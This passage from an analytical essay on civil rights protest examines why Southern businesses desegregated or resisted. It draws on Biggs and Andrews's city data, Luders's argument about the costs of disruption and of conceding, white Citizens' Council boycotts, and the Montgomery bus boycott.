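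Students may also have held sit-ins where they sensed that merchants were ready to give in, which no census figure would show. But most of the sit-ins began before students anywhere had seen a store concede, so they had little basis for judging which merchants would.

Desegregation was also more likely where Black residents had more purchasing power, as would be expected if the boycotts hurt businesses. The median city's Black residents had a combined income of $4 million a year. Raising this to $22 million, which only a tenth of the cities exceeded, would almost quintuple the odds of desegregation by the end of 1961. Higher average Black income also seemed to help, but that result was less certain because it lost statistical significance in the check that left out one city at a time. A city's dependence on retail jobs had a clear effect only with the council's list, and the presence of white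 segregationist organizations made desegregation less likely with CORE's list.

Large NAACP branches made desegregation more likely, though they did not make sit-ins more likely. A city with 354 NAACP members had almost four times the odds of desegregating as a city with 22. Biggs and Andrews interpret this as a division of labor, in which small activist groups spread the protest and older organizations with many members secured the gains. In most cities, established Black leaders negotiated without the students' direct involvement.

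### Cities that changed without a sit-in

More than half of the 90 cities that desegregated their lunch counters had no sit-in before mid-April 1960. Some may have had protests later, but cities such as Orlando, Florida, and Fredericksburg, Virginia, desegregated after very little protest. Both were near cities where students had protested.

A merchant in such a city could learn two things from neighboring cities. A sit-in nearby was a warning that the students might come to his store next, so he could expect disruption costs before he lost any sales. And once a neighboring city had desegregated its lunch counters, he could see how white customers reacted. Time's *Retail Trade* cited a Southern Regional Council report that merchants in eight desegregated cities, including Nashville and Winston-Salem, had not been harmed financially. The council had a motive to reassure merchants because it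 wanted more stores to desegregate, but Wright's later research supports the report.

Biggs and Andrews found signs of both kinds of influence. Cities closer to sit-ins elsewhere were more likely to have desegregated by the end of 1960, even if they had no sit-in of their own. This association disappeared when they compared only cities within the same state. Nearly all the variation in closeness to sit-ins was between states, so the association could reflect something else that set states like North Carolina apart.

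The evidence that desegregation spread from city to city is stronger. The study tracked cities that were still segregated in mid-August 1960 to test whether they desegregated sooner when nearby places already had. Tallahassee, Florida, was about average in how close it was to desegregated cities, while Covington, Kentucky, was closer than nine in ten. Moving a city from Tallahassee's position to Covington's would have quadrupled its rate of desegregation over the next month. The effect held within states but had faded away by the summer of 1961. Few cities were desegregating by then, and only 12 of the 90 joined CORE's lists after early December 1960.

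These results cannot show whether merchants in cities without protest were more afraid of a sit-in or more reassured by their neighbors' experience. Biggs and Andrews recommend case studies of these cities, which scholars of movements have tended to ignore.

### Where protest may work less well

Biggs and Andrews limit how far they apply their result. The students targeted businesses rather than governments, and these businesses were unusually exposed because they were downtown, where the conflict was highly visible, and already relied partly on Black customers. Biggs and Andrews expect disruptive protest to have less effect when few people see it or when the target does not depend on the people the movement represents. If a factory sells nothing to local residents, for instance, they cannot block its lunch trade or stop buying from it.

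The sit-ins also spread across the South within weeks. A merchant in one city could read about protests in dozens of others and had good reason to expect more. A campaign in only one city or a few may not put the same pressure on its targets.

The study also counts a city as having had a sit-in whether a handful of students took part or a thousand, and it leaves out protest after mid-April 1960. The result fits Luders's argument, but Biggs and Andrews measured citywide conditions that should raise or lower stores' losses, such as sit-ins and Black incomes. They did not measure what any store lost or what its owner feared losing.

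## Which kinds of business protest could hurt

Students could hurt a dime store because it sold to Black customers and needed a calm street outside, but they had no such leverage over a cotton mill. Luders uses his case studies to document how vulnerability to protest differed by line of business. As Biggs and Andrews summarize his claim, the most vulnerable businesses were those located downtown, those that depended on Black customers, and the local branches of national companies whose reputations could suffer outside the South. Farming and manufacturing were less vulnerable.

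The claim is about disruption costs only, and conceding also cost more in some sectors than in others.

### Stores, hotels and theatres

Downtown retailers could lose Black and white customers at once. In Birmingham in 1963 they were losing an average of $750,000 a week, according to Time's *The Boycott Road to Rights*, partly because Black shoppers boycotted them and partly because white shoppers feared violence downtown. But retailers also worried about conceding, and some worried about the whole district as well as their own store. Wright cites a Greensboro department store owner who feared that serving Black customers would turn that part of downtown into "a kind of ghetto". Luders would expect stores to waver when disruption and concession costs were both high, as they apparently were here. Greensboro's merchants did waver, refusing a compromise in the spring and then opening their counters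 in July.

National chains also had to worry about customers in the North, and their famous names made them obvious targets in the South. When Black women in Jackson, Mississippi, launched a "Don't Buy on Capitol Street" campaign, they stationed pickets outside J. C. Penney. But national ownership could also make conceding more costly. In Austin, Texas, the managers of Woolworth's and Kress refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". The chains tended to defend segregation as local custom, describe themselves as good neighbors, and wait for other stores to desegregate with them.

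It is unclear how much these companies worried about their national reputations. Russell and Lamme, in *Business Responses to the Civil Rights Movement*, examined magazines, newspapers and the public relations trade press and found that business in general was slow to respond, taking a public stand only when the riots of the mid-1960s drove it to. This is weak evidence about the chains, since a head office can tell a store to integrate without announcing it, as Woolworth's regional office did in Greensboro.

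Most hotels and sit-down restaurants had refused to serve Black customers at all, so they had no Black business to lose in a boycott. Protesters could still deter white customers by picketing, but owners mainly feared losing those customers to segregated rivals if they conceded. That makes most of these businesses resisters in Luders's terms. Atlanta's mayor, Ivan Allen, remembered three or four years of endless meetings with the owners, in which every agreement left the people involved split "in every direction".

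Theatres are harder to classify. Many sold Black customers tickets for a separate balcony, so they had some Black trade to lose, but they also had white customers who might object to sharing the main floor.

### The count of May 1963

The Justice Department tracked desegregation in 560 cities. Biggs and Andrews report how many had at least one desegregated facility of each kind by May 1963.

| Facility | Cities with at least one desegregated |
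|---|---|
| Lunch counters | 204 |
| Hotels or motels | 163 |
| Restaurants | 141 |
| Theatres | 109 |

Lunch counters came first, as Luders's claim predicts, since the stores that ran them already depended on Black shoppers. The comparison with restaurants is especially useful because both served food to seated customers, so white customers' objections to sharing the room should have been similar. The count may even understate the gap between the two, because most cities probably had more restaurants than lunch counters, and so more chances for at least one restaurant to desegregate.

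Lunch counters may also have led the list because students went to them first and in the greatest numbers. If students had spent the spring of 1960 in hotel lobbies, hotels might have led instead. Students chose lunch counters partly because the stores were vulnerable, so the two explanations overlap, and the count cannot separate them.

Exposure to protest does not explain the rest of the order well. Hotels ranked ahead of restaurants, although neither had much Black trade to lose. Perhaps hotel owners expected few Black guests and so thought conceding would cost little, while restaurant owners worried about losing white regulars. Theatres came last even though they could lose the Black customers who sat in their balconies, but a small city might have had only one or two theatres, and so fewer chances to appear on the list.

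The order may also have changed quickly. In November 1963 a Justice Department memo described a "curious patchwork pattern", in which most lunch counters had integrated but not restaurants, and theatres had integrated but not drive-ins. Theatres may therefore have caught up within six months, which would be odd if their place in May reflected a lasting feature of the business. Also, a single desegregated hotel could put a city on the list even if every other hotel there still refused Black guests.

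### Factories and plantations

Black families could hardly boycott a textile mill, because it sold its cloth to distant buyers and a shirt does not show which mill wove the cloth. They could not easily strike either, because the mills almost completely excluded Black workers from tending machines, a practice Wright traces back to the Civil War. Conceding would have meant opening those jobs to Black workers, and the mill's white workers would probably have objected. Southern firms kept separate job ladders for Black and white employees, and Black wages typically peaked about where white wages began. Wright describes these divisions as extremely stable, and even the federal government had trouble changing them. In 1961 President Kennedy ordered companies with government contracts to take "affirmative action" towards fair employment, but early reports found only slight gains.

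Manufacturers of everyday goods were much easier to hurt. In 1962, 300 ministers in Detroit asked their congregations to stop buying Tip Top bread and Borden's milk. Both companies soon hired or promoted Black workers, and Time reported that 40 others did the same in response. In Boston, Continental Baking hired eight Black salesmen after a 29-day boycott. People buy bread and milk often, know the brands, and can usually find another on the same shelf. A manufacturer's exposure depended largely on whether the protesters bought its product and could easily replace it.

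These were Northern campaigns for jobs, and a big bakery can hire eight salesmen at little cost, so the companies were probably accommodators. But during a boycott in Los Angeles, Anheuser-Busch showed that it was ready to hire Black truck drivers, while the Teamsters union was not ready to accept them. However much the boycott hurt, the brewer could not end it by agreeing to the demand.

Planters were resisters, and even harder to pressure than mill owners. A cotton planter had no shoppers to lose, and many of the Black families nearby were sharecroppers, who farmed his land in return for part of the crop. A strike at picking time could have hurt him, but the strikers would have risked both their homes and their living. Planters also had reason to fear free voting, the movement's main demand in the countryside, because in counties with large Black populations they could have lost their influence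 over local government.

Luders contrasts a successful voter registration drive in Atlanta with the "stunning defeat" of a similar drive in Greenwood, a town in Mississippi's cotton country. This contrast fits the prediction, although the Greenwood drive directly targeted the officials who controlled registration, not the planters who backed them.

### Little Rock and lost investment

Banks and property owners had no lunch counters for students to occupy, but they would lose money if new employers stayed away, because they could not easily move their loans and buildings to another city. Conceding would cost them little directly, since the merchants would be the ones to serve Black customers and risk losing white ones. Banks and property owners therefore had reason to press merchants and officials to settle. The real estate magnate Sidney Smyer did so in Birmingham, though Young quotes him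 as saying he was still a segregationist.

Little Rock became the standard warning about lost investment. In September 1957 Arkansas's governor, Orval Faubus, used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School, and President Eisenhower sent in the army to protect them. The city's public high schools were then closed for the 1958–59 school year. UALR Public Radio's *The Economics of Public Schools* (2015) calls the crisis an economic disaster and reports that no other industry relocated to the city for four years. When chambers of commerce across the South asked Everett Tucker, who recruited industry for Little Rock's chamber, what they should learn from the crisis, he told them to keep their public schools open. UALR Public Radio (2017) describes how fear of "another Little Rock" persuaded many business leaders to deal more constructively with civil rights.

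The four-year gap means little unless we know how often industries had moved to Little Rock before it. It also leaves out any growth of firms already there. Time's *Arkansas Catalyst* reported that 194 industries arrived or expanded in Arkansas in 1956, investing $130 million, but those figures cover the whole state, so they cannot serve as a baseline for the city.

Businesses kept investing elsewhere in Arkansas. In 1958, during the crisis, business leaders in the town of Conway announced that Baldwin Piano would open a branch plant there, according to the Faulkner County Historical Society's *The Industrialization of Conway*. The Winthrop Rockefeller Institute's *Winthrop and the Arkansas Industrial Development Commission* credits the state's development agency with some 90,000 new jobs during Rockefeller's time as its chairman. The institute is named after Rockefeller, so it may overstate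 the number. Still, some of the investment that Little Rock lost may have gone to other towns in the state, which would not have helped Little Rock's banks and landlords.

People at the time disagreed about whether the conflict over schools had set back industry in the South. In *South Hurt Industrially?* (1957), Southern School News put the question to correspondents across the region and summed up their answers as yes and no, but mostly no. In Arkansas, Faubus denied any harm. Rockefeller said on television that there was damage but that he would need six months to tell how much. A Chamber of Commerce official in Little Rock agreed that the events had done harm.

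Elsewhere the evidence was mixed. An officer of one of the country's largest corporations told North Carolina's governor, Luther Hodges, that segregation had no effect on where the company built. A Georgia power company executive called on six likely investors outside the South, and none intended to change plans. But the president of Globe Union, a Milwaukee battery maker, told Florida's governor that his moderate stand had "greatly influenced" the choice of Tampa for a million-dollar plant. When Oklahoma wrote to several thousand firms about a tour to promote the state, roughly 350 asked about integration.

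These answers came only weeks after the troops arrived, and companies plan factories far in advance. Many of the people questioned also had a reason to play down the problem. One correspondent told Southern School News that development officials had to be "cheer-leaders", and another that businessmen avoided saying anything that might harm the regional economy. Companies did not want to offend customers by taking a side. The survey therefore cannot rule out a real loss, but it does not support the idea that investors were deserting the South in general.

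Luders's argument depends more on what business leaders feared than on what they actually lost. The invitations to Tucker are better evidence of that fear than a governor's public assurances, because people don't seek advice about a danger they don't believe in. But business leaders who feared "another Little Rock" feared closed schools and soldiers in the streets, and they could try to avoid those by supporting either desegregation or quick, quiet arrests of protesters. Little Rock's own merchants had seen what a racial crisis could do to their city, but whatever they had learned about investors did not persuade them to desegregate their lunch counters during the sit-ins of 1960, three years later.

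### Two measures of a city's economy

Biggs and Andrews included two measures of local businesses' exposure in their comparison of 334 cities. They expected both to make desegregation more likely, but neither gave much support to the claim about sectors.

The first is the number of workers in plants owned by the country's 1,000 largest industrial corporations, as a percentage of the city's employed residents. Biggs and Andrews used it to measure a city's ties to the national economy. In their three main models, each extra percentage point multiplied the odds of desegregation by 0.98 or 0.99, but none of these estimates was clearly different from 1, the value that means no effect.

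This provides almost no evidence about national chains, because the measure counts factory workers and excludes Woolworth's employees. Luders expects manufacturers to be among the less exposed businesses, so cities with many large factories should not have been especially quick to desegregate their lunch counters. The measure is also rough. Its average is 13 percent but its highest value is 186 percent, presumably because some plants employed many people from outside the city and because Biggs and Andrews had to estimate each plant's workforce from broad size bands.

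The result counts somewhat against the lesson that business leaders drew from Little Rock. If worry about outside investors made cities more willing to settle, one might expect cities with many plants owned by large corporations to have settled sooner. But a city still trying to attract its first big factory may have worried more about its image than one that already had several.

The second measure is the percentage of workers employed in shops, restaurants and bars. Each extra percentage point multiplied the odds of desegregation by 1.10 by the end of 1960 and by 1.03 by the end of 1961, but neither estimate was statistically significant. Only the model based on the Southern Regional Council's list gave a clear result, with each point multiplying the odds by 1.34. At that rate, a city where 18.1 percent of workers had such jobs would have almost three times the odds of a city with 14.5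 percent, an effect Biggs and Andrews call implausibly large. The council's list and CORE's agree on 92 percent of the cities, so a result found with only one of them depends on how a few cities are classified.

The weak result is not surprising. The retail share varied little, with most cities within about three percentage points of the average, and a larger share does not mean that any particular store had more Black customers. Lunch counters were also widespread. In North Carolina, every city in the study had several, and cities with and without sit-ins had similar numbers. The total income of a city's Black residents, a closer measure of what a merchant could lose, did predict desegregation by the end of 1961.

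Biggs and Andrews defend measuring the economy city by city, because protesters targeted whole downtown districts and merchants usually responded together. City-level measurement makes sense for explaining why Nashville desegregated before Memphis. But Luders's claim about sectors is that a dime store should give in sooner than a hotel or a cotton mill in the same city, and a study of lunch counters alone cannot test that. A better test would compare different businesses within each city and record how much protest each one faced. The Justice Department's count comes closer because it covers four kinds of business, but it does not include the amount of protest against each.

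## White boycotts and the cost of giving in

Letting Black customers sit at a lunch counter cost a store almost nothing in itself, because it already had the seats and staff and already sold goods to Black shoppers a few aisles away. The concession cost came from the risk that white customers would quietly shop elsewhere, segregationist groups would organize a boycott, or officials or violent opponents would punish the owner.

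Owners worried about how white customers would react even when the demand involved some building work. In 1938 the NAACP in Mobile, Alabama, asked Berney Strauss, the president of a dry goods company, to provide rest rooms for Black women and children. According to Webb's *Jewish Merchants and Black Customers in the Age of Jim Crow*, Black shoppers made up a large share of Strauss's business, and he seemed sympathetic when he met the delegation, but he then backed out. He said that such facilities were "not a custom of department stores in the South" and did not mention expense.

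### Customers who would quietly leave

In Greensboro in 1960, the chairman of the committee set up to resolve the sit-in crisis said store managers feared that if they served everyone, they would lose enough diners to "the nonintegrated eating establishments in our city" to turn a profitable food department into a losing one. Cook, Jones and colleagues (2021) cite him in *Competition and Discrimination in Public Accommodations*, along with a saying of the time, "A host follows the customs of his community or he suffers economically." They found the same fear far from the South, in Dickinson, North Dakota, where a resident reported in 1948 that several local businesses were glad to serve Black customers but did not want to advertise for them because some of their regulars were prejudiced.

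Owners who talk like this may be blaming their customers for a prejudice of their own. *Competition and Consumer Discrimination* (Jones, Logan and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the same research group, tests whether customers' prejudice influenced owners' decisions. In its model, some white customers dislike eating or lodging alongside Black customers. An owner who serves everyone gains Black customers but loses some white ones to segregated rivals. Because of this trade-off, the ratio of non-discriminatory to discriminatory firms is proportional to the ratio of Black to white customers. If a county's white population shrinks while its Black population stays the same, a larger share of its businesses should serve everyone.

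To test this, Jones and colleagues used two events that changed the mix of customers for reasons other than how local businesses treated Black people: the deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War, which hit some counties harder than others, and the migration of Black Southerners to the North, which they predicted from conditions in the places the migrants left. Simply comparing counties would not have been a valid test, since Black families may have moved to places where businesses already welcomed them. The researchers counted non-discriminatory hotels, restaurants, bars and gas stations in the *Green Books*, a series of travel guides for Black motorists, and took the total number of businesses from the Census of Business.

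Hotels responded as the model predicts. The paper's *Appendix For Competition and Consumer Discrimination in Public Accommodations* (2025) counts neighboring counties as part of a hotel's market, because guests travel. On that basis, a 10 percent larger rise in the ratio of Black to white residents raised the ratio of non-discriminatory to discriminatory hotels by 2.5 percent when estimated using war deaths, or 4.9 percent when estimated using migration. The response was smaller for restaurants and bars, and most estimates for gas stations show no clear effect. This may be because gas station customers hardly share a room, though the paper does not test that explanation.

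These effects are modest. Cook and colleagues estimated a larger response in 2021, but still calculated that it would have taken several world wars to open even a quarter of an area's businesses to everyone.

Non-discrimination increased mostly in the least competitive markets, which is the more useful result for Luders's argument. A town's only hotel risks little by accepting Black guests, because white guests who object have nowhere else nearby to sleep. A Greensboro dime store was within walking distance of segregated restaurants, so the same prejudice among its customers could cost it much more. The concession cost depended on rivals' policies as well as customers' prejudice.

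Hotels that served everyone also charged more than segregated hotels in the same market. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the number of segregated hotels, which had to compete with one another for guests. Higher prices might have made up for some of the lost business from white customers, but these data cover only hotels and are weak evidence of what a lunch counter could charge.

The study relies on the *Green Books*, which listed only some of the businesses that served Black travelers, and an increase in listings could come from new hotels as well as from old ones that changed their rules. The results held up when Jones and colleagues controlled for changes in Black incomes and for each county's number of manufacturing workers in 1940. But when they controlled for growth in the raw number of NAACP chapters, instead of the transformed number they preferred, the estimates fell slightly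 and lost statistical significance. The study supports the claim that white customers' preferences affected what owners did. But it covers the whole country in the 1940s, when few owners faced protest, so it cannot show how many customers a Southern store would have lost in 1960.

### The Citizens' Councils

Customers who leave a store on their own may return, but an organization can name the store, hand out leaflets, and keep a boycott going after most shoppers would have lost interest. The best-known such organizations were the Citizens' Councils, which white opponents of the *Brown* decision began forming in Mississippi in 1954. By 1956 the Councils claimed 80,000 members in that state, according to the University of Mississippi Libraries' *Finding Aid for the Citizens’ Council Collection*. They also had a national body by then. Members of Congress appeared on its weekly public affairs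 program, according to the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *The Citizens’ Council*.

The Councils put economic pressure on Black people who challenged segregation. In 1955 Black parents in Orangeburg, South Carolina, signed petitions to desegregate the schools. That October, the magazine *Jet* reported that the mayor led a Council boycott that kept almost every distributor from delivering bread, milk and groceries to Black neighborhoods. Stories of Struggle's *The Squeeze* also records that Ladson Stukes, aged 65, told *Jet* his name would stay on the list of signers until the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall came and told him to remove it. The boycott showed any merchant in town that the Council could cut off a person's suppliers as well as his customers.

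Segregationists attacked national brands for much less than desegregating a counter. Time's *THE SOUTH* reported that segregationists in parts of the Deep South urged boycotts of Ford, Falstaff beer and Philip Morris cigarettes, nicknamed "The Three Fs". According to Bunk, they objected to Philip Morris because it had supported the Urban League, a civil rights organization, and they held Ford responsible for the racial views of the Ford Foundation. They also boycotted Philco, an electronics company, for sponsoring a television play that they thought showed an interracial couple, though both actors were Black.

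A segregationist paper in St. Louis printed a photograph of Karl Vollmer, vice president of the brewer Falstaff, handing a check to an NAACP official. Copies circulated in the Mississippi Delta, and sales there fell. Vollmer flew to Jackson and declared that no officer of Falstaff had ever commented on the NAACP's principles, "favorably or otherwise". Officials of the Jackson Citizens' Council then cleared the company. Time found that sales had recovered, but that some Black drinkers in Memphis, angered by Vollmer's statement, had switched to other brands.

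Time does not report how far sales fell, so the boycott may have done little damage to a large brewer. But it was enough to make a vice president fly out to address it. A local merchant had no sales in other states to make up for the loss. Unlike scattered angry customers, the Council also had the standing to tell its followers that the quarrel was over. Vollmer could therefore expect an apology to bring the sales back, which made it worth offering.

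Few local stores appear in this record as victims of white boycotts. The Councils had no reason to boycott stores that never defied them, so the threat may have influenced many merchants who were never boycotted. Luders argues that fear of retaliatory boycotts by white customers did make merchants less likely to desegregate.

### Officials and violent opponents

An owner who could survive a white boycott might still be unable to defy the city government. Biggs and Andrews note that the city commission in Albany, Georgia, blocked local businesses when they tried to concede. Officials in Birmingham threatened merchants in 1962. In Orangeburg, the mayor led the boycott, so official and private retaliation were no longer distinct. Such threats add to the concession cost even if every white customer would stay.

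Violence against merchants who broke racial rules had a long history. In 1868 Klansmen in Franklin, Tennessee, shot dead S. A. Bierfield, a young Russian Jewish storekeeper who had been friendly with his Black customers. In 1899 a mob in Tallulah, Louisiana, lynched five Sicilian storekeepers who had traded with Black and white customers on equal terms. Webb describes Jewish merchants in later decades taking great care to avoid offense. One refused to stock certain ready-to-wear clothes for white customers, so nobody could claim a Black person had tried them on.

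It is harder to show that violence kept lunch counters segregated in 1960. Biggs and Andrews recorded whether each city's county had seen any racial violence between 1955 and 1959, and found no clear effect on desegregation. That does not rule out fear among merchants. A white store owner may have learned little about the danger to himself from attacks on Black residents, and a yes-or-no measure does not distinguish a single incident from a campaign of bombings.

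### White organizations in the 334 cities

The same study gives the best available estimate of the effect of organized opposition. Biggs and Andrews recorded whether each county had a white racial organization, such as a Citizens' Council. By the end of 1960, such an organization had reduced a city's odds of desegregating by about five-sixths, enough to lower an even chance to roughly 14 percent. By the end of 1961, the reduction was about three-quarters.

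This effect seems to reflect merchants' decisions more than protesters'. Sit-ins were no less common in cities with a white organization in the county, once Biggs and Andrews allowed for other conditions, but stores there were less likely to give in. One would expect this pattern if the organizations raised the cost of conceding without reducing the disruption.

A county's vote for strict segregationist candidates, a rough measure of how hostile ordinary customers were to desegregation, also mattered. Raising that vote from 58 percent, the median, to 98 percent would have made the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 three-quarters lower. By the end of 1961, this effect had weakened and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of organizations lasted. Perhaps merchants learned from neighboring cities that white shoppers would put up with integrated counters, but had no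 such reassurance about the Councils.

The result for organizations is much weaker with the Southern Regional Council's list of desegregated cities. The odds fall by only about half, and the estimate is not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a cut of 85 percent to an increase of 50 percent, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the larger figure. Part of the difference may come from Kentucky, where the council listed seven more desegregated cities than CORE did. Biggs and Andrews had no data on white organizations in Kentucky or the other two border states and filled in the average, which would tend to obscure any effect there.

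The organizations may also have partly reflected local support for segregation. White residents formed them where they felt most strongly about it, and a vote for governor measures that feeling only roughly. The measure also doesn't record how large or active an organization was. By 1958 a Charleston newspaper described South Carolina's Councils as on a "siesta", and their membership never again rose above one thousand, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Citizens' Councils*. Yet the state's merchants, who had plenty to fear even without an active Council, held out through the mass arrests of 1960 and 1961.

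### Caught between two boycotts

Suppose a Black boycott costs a store $3,000 a week and would last another 40 weeks, for a total of $120,000. If the owner desegregates, the boycott ends, but white customers worth $1,000 a week stay away for ten weeks. Conceding costs $10,000, so the store is an accommodator and should settle quickly.

If a Citizens' Council now pickets any store that settles, and white customers worth $4,000 a week stay away for 26 weeks, conceding costs the owner $104,000. The owner would still save $16,000 by settling, but a few more weeks of white pickets would erase that saving. The Black boycott costs the store the same as before, but the Council has made the store a vacillator by raising the cost of conceding.

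An owner facing a single boycott can end it by conceding, but when an opposing movement also threatens to boycott, conceding ends one boycott and starts another. The owner can then stop the second only by reversing the concession, which restarts the first. Each reversal relieves whichever pressure is worse at the moment, so a firm may swing back and forth even if its managers have no convictions on the matter and calculate carefully. Strauss's sympathy and retreat in Mobile look like a small-scale example, as does Falstaff's disclaimer, which won back white drinkers in the Delta and lost Black ones in Memphis.

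The American retail chain Target has faced both kinds of pressure. After police killed George Floyd in 2020 in Minneapolis, Target's home city, the company expanded its diversity programs. In May 2023 conservative customers objected to its merchandise for Pride Month, a celebration of gay and transgender people, and some threatened store workers. Target withdrew some of the items. Comparable sales, which exclude newly opened stores, fell 5.4 percent that quarter, and the company partly blamed the reaction.

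In January 2025 Target announced it was ending its diversity goals. Three days earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to look for companies whose diversity programs might break the law, so Target had to consider the government as well as its customers. Black activists and clergy responded with boycotts. Jamal Bryant, a pastor near Atlanta, asked churchgoers to stay away for the 40 days of Lent and then extended the campaign. Comparable sales fell 3.8 percent between February and April. Brian Cornell, then Target's chief executive, attributed the drop to the reaction to the January decision, weak consumer confidence and uncertainty over tariffs, but said the company could not reliably separate their effects.

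Neither drop in sales by itself measures the effect of a boycott, and the two quarters differed in many other ways. Target could observe what its customers did after it cut the programs, but it could only predict what it would have lost to a conservative boycott or a federal investigation if it had kept them. A merchant in Greensboro could likewise only predict the white reaction.

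## Montgomery: a bus company that was not allowed to concede

Greensboro merchants could desegregate their lunch counters whenever they chose, even if they feared the consequences, but the company that ran the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, was not free to do the same. In April 1956, more than four months into a boycott, it told its drivers to stop separating passengers by race. The city sued, and a judge ordered the company to resume segregation.

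### A company that lived on Black riders

Montgomery City Lines was a subsidiary of National City Lines, a Chicago firm that also ran the buses in Mobile. About three-quarters of the passengers in Montgomery were Black. On 5 December 1955 nearly all of them stayed off the buses to protest the trial of Rosa Parks, whom police had arrested four days earlier for refusing to give up her seat. The organizers had planned a one-day boycott, but support was so strong that they decided that afternoon to continue it, as Thornton (1996) recounts in *Montgomery, Ala., Bus Boycott*. They founded the Montgomery Improvement Association (MIA) to run the boycott and chose a young minister, Martin Luther King, as its president.

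Young puts the company's losses at about $3,000 a day in fares, or 30,000 rides at the usual ten-cent fare. The company's monthly reports, now in the Alabama Department of Archives and History, record steep falls in revenue and mileage starting that December.

The company first tried to save money by cutting service to most Black districts from the evening of 10 December, according to *Montgomery City Lines to limit service*, an entry in the Stanford King Institute's chronology of King's life. On 3 January the company told the city commission, the three elected officials who governed Montgomery, that it was losing up to 22 cents a mile and would have to shut down unless fares doubled. The King Institute reports that the commission approved an increase the next day, but the New Pittsburgh Courier gives the new adult fare as 15 cents, well short of double. If every Black passenger had left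 and every white passenger had stayed, a 15-cent fare would have brought in three-eighths of the old revenue, and a doubled fare only half.

Waiting for the boycott to collapse also failed, because boycotters had other ways to get to work. *Lending a Hand* (Ferleger and Lavallee, 2017) counts 18 Black-owned taxi companies with about 210 cabs, which at first carried boycotters for the price of a bus ride. When police began enforcing a minimum taxi fare, the MIA organized car pools. In late January the bus company restored normal service on three mostly Black routes, and its manager noticed no increase in passengers there.

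### Did the law forbid the first demand?

The MIA's first requests would have kept the buses segregated. On Montgomery's buses the front ten seats were for whites, even when no white passenger was aboard, and the back ten were in theory for Black passengers. As the bus filled, the driver could reassign the sixteen seats in between by ordering seated Black passengers to get up. In Mobile, Black passengers filled the bus from the back and white passengers from the front, and nobody had to give up a seat. The MIA asked for the Mobile plan, politer drivers, and Black drivers on mostly Black routes. The city and the company turned down all three requests at a four-hour meeting on 8 December, according to the King Institute's *Montgomery city officials reject MIA proposals*.

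The company's lawyer, Jack Crenshaw, insisted that the Mobile plan would break state and city law. He argued that Black residents who disliked the law should get it changed and leave the company alone.

Crenshaw's reading of the law was weak. *Browder v. Gayle* (1956), the decision by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama that later settled the matter, reprints the state statute and the city ordinance. Both required separate seating and told drivers to assign passengers to their sections. Neither set the number of seats in each section or required a driver to make a seated passenger stand. A 1947 state provision allowed drivers to reassign passengers but did not require them to. If the statute had banned the plan, the bus company's parent would have been breaking it every day in Mobile, which was also under Alabama law.

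Under the city ordinance, passengers who refused to take a seat in their assigned section committed an offense only "if there is such a seat vacant". Southern Changes' *The Origins of the Montgomery Bus Boycott* traces this protection to a 1900 boycott of the city's streetcars and adds that drivers often ignored it. When the driver told Parks's row to move, the back of the bus had only standing room. The practice the company defended therefore seems to have fit the ordinance less well than the plan the company rejected.

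Crenshaw's side did have one practical objection. As passengers got off a full bus, the empty seats would be scattered, and new white passengers might have to sit among Black ones. The MIA replied that Black passengers would voluntarily move back and white passengers forward. But Crenshaw also gave a reason unrelated to the statutes, the fear of looking soft that Baron and Diermeier modelled. *Rebellion in Montgomery* (Kennedy, 1989) reports his warning that if the company granted the demands, Black residents "would go about boasting of a victory".

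The other two demands did not depend on the seating laws. The company promised to discipline rude drivers if anyone reported them, but did not expect to hire Black drivers. Crenshaw cited the union contract, which Glennon (1991), in *The Role of Law in the Civil Rights Movement*, considers an excuse. In December, then, the company was unwilling to concede and could use the law as a respectable reason to refuse.

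### From better seating to no segregation

For years, Black residents had directed most of their requests for the Mobile plan to the city. The Women's Political Council, a Black civic group, proposed it to the city commission in October 1952, and Black leaders pressed for it again in late 1953 and early 1954. After police arrested a Black teenager, Claudette Colvin, in March 1955, representatives of the city and the company promised a better seating policy. That spring, Clyde Sellers, an outspoken segregationist, defeated the commission's one racial liberal, and the other two commissioners became less accommodating.

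The boycott talks stalled in January 1956. The MIA's lawyer, Fred Gray, wanted to challenge segregated seating itself in federal court, but the MIA's board didn't approve the suit until 31 January, the day after a bomb hit King's home. Gray filed it on 1 February. After that, the Mobile plan would no longer have satisfied the MIA.

The concessions needed to settle a bus boycott could grow quickly. In June 1956, two weeks into a boycott in Tallahassee, Florida, a bus company there offered first-come seating without racial mixing on the same seat, and Black drivers on mostly Black routes. Montgomery's company had refused nearly the same terms the previous December. Time's *Battle of the Buses* reports that the leaders of the Tallahassee boycott rejected the offer and demanded an end to segregated seating.

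### The company tries to give in

In early April 1956 the president of Montgomery's bus company said the company would be "tickled" if the law changed. Later that month the company found a reason to act as if it had. A federal appeals court had ruled against segregated buses in Columbia, South Carolina, in *Flemming v. South Carolina Electric & Gas*, and on 23 April the Supreme Court dismissed the Columbia company's appeal in a brief order. Glennon explains that the appeals court had sent the case back for trial, so there was no final judgment to review. The King Institute's *Supreme Court affirms Flemming* repeats the common misunderstanding that the justices had upheld the ruling.

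Montgomery City Lines told its drivers that day to stop enforcing segregation, but Mayor William Gayle announced that the city would keep enforcing it. On 24 April the president of the state's Public Service Commission, without consulting the other two commissioners, telegraphed the parent company in Chicago and ordered all carriers to obey the segregation laws "or suffer the consequences". On 25 April, according to the King Institute, a vice president of National City Lines promised to stand behind any driver arrested for refusing to segregate, while Gayle and Sellers hinted that they might revoke the company's franchise or seek an injunction. The city filed suit on 1 May. The King Institute's *Judge Walter B. Jones orders Montgomery City Lines to enforce segregation* records that on 9 May Jones upheld the segregation laws and ordered the company to drop its new policy, and that the company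 said it would comply.

It is hard to tell how much the boycott caused this change. The company's lawyers told the court that passengers could sue for damages if it kept segregating after *Flemming*. White juries were unlikely to award much, so the legal argument may have been a dignified way to stop losing money. But Shoals Transit, in northwestern Alabama, also stopped enforcing segregation that April and gave the same legal reason. Only a third of its passengers were Black, according to AlabamaMosaic, so it had much less to fear from a boycott than a company whose passengers were three-quarters Black. Evidently a company could respond to the ruling without having suffered losses like those in Montgomery.

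Even then, the company did not accept everything the MIA had first asked for. On 25 April, while defending integrated seating, its parent, National City Lines, told the MIA that it could not guarantee that Black drivers would be hired, according to *Becoming King*, a book about Martin Luther King Jr.

### Browder v. Gayle

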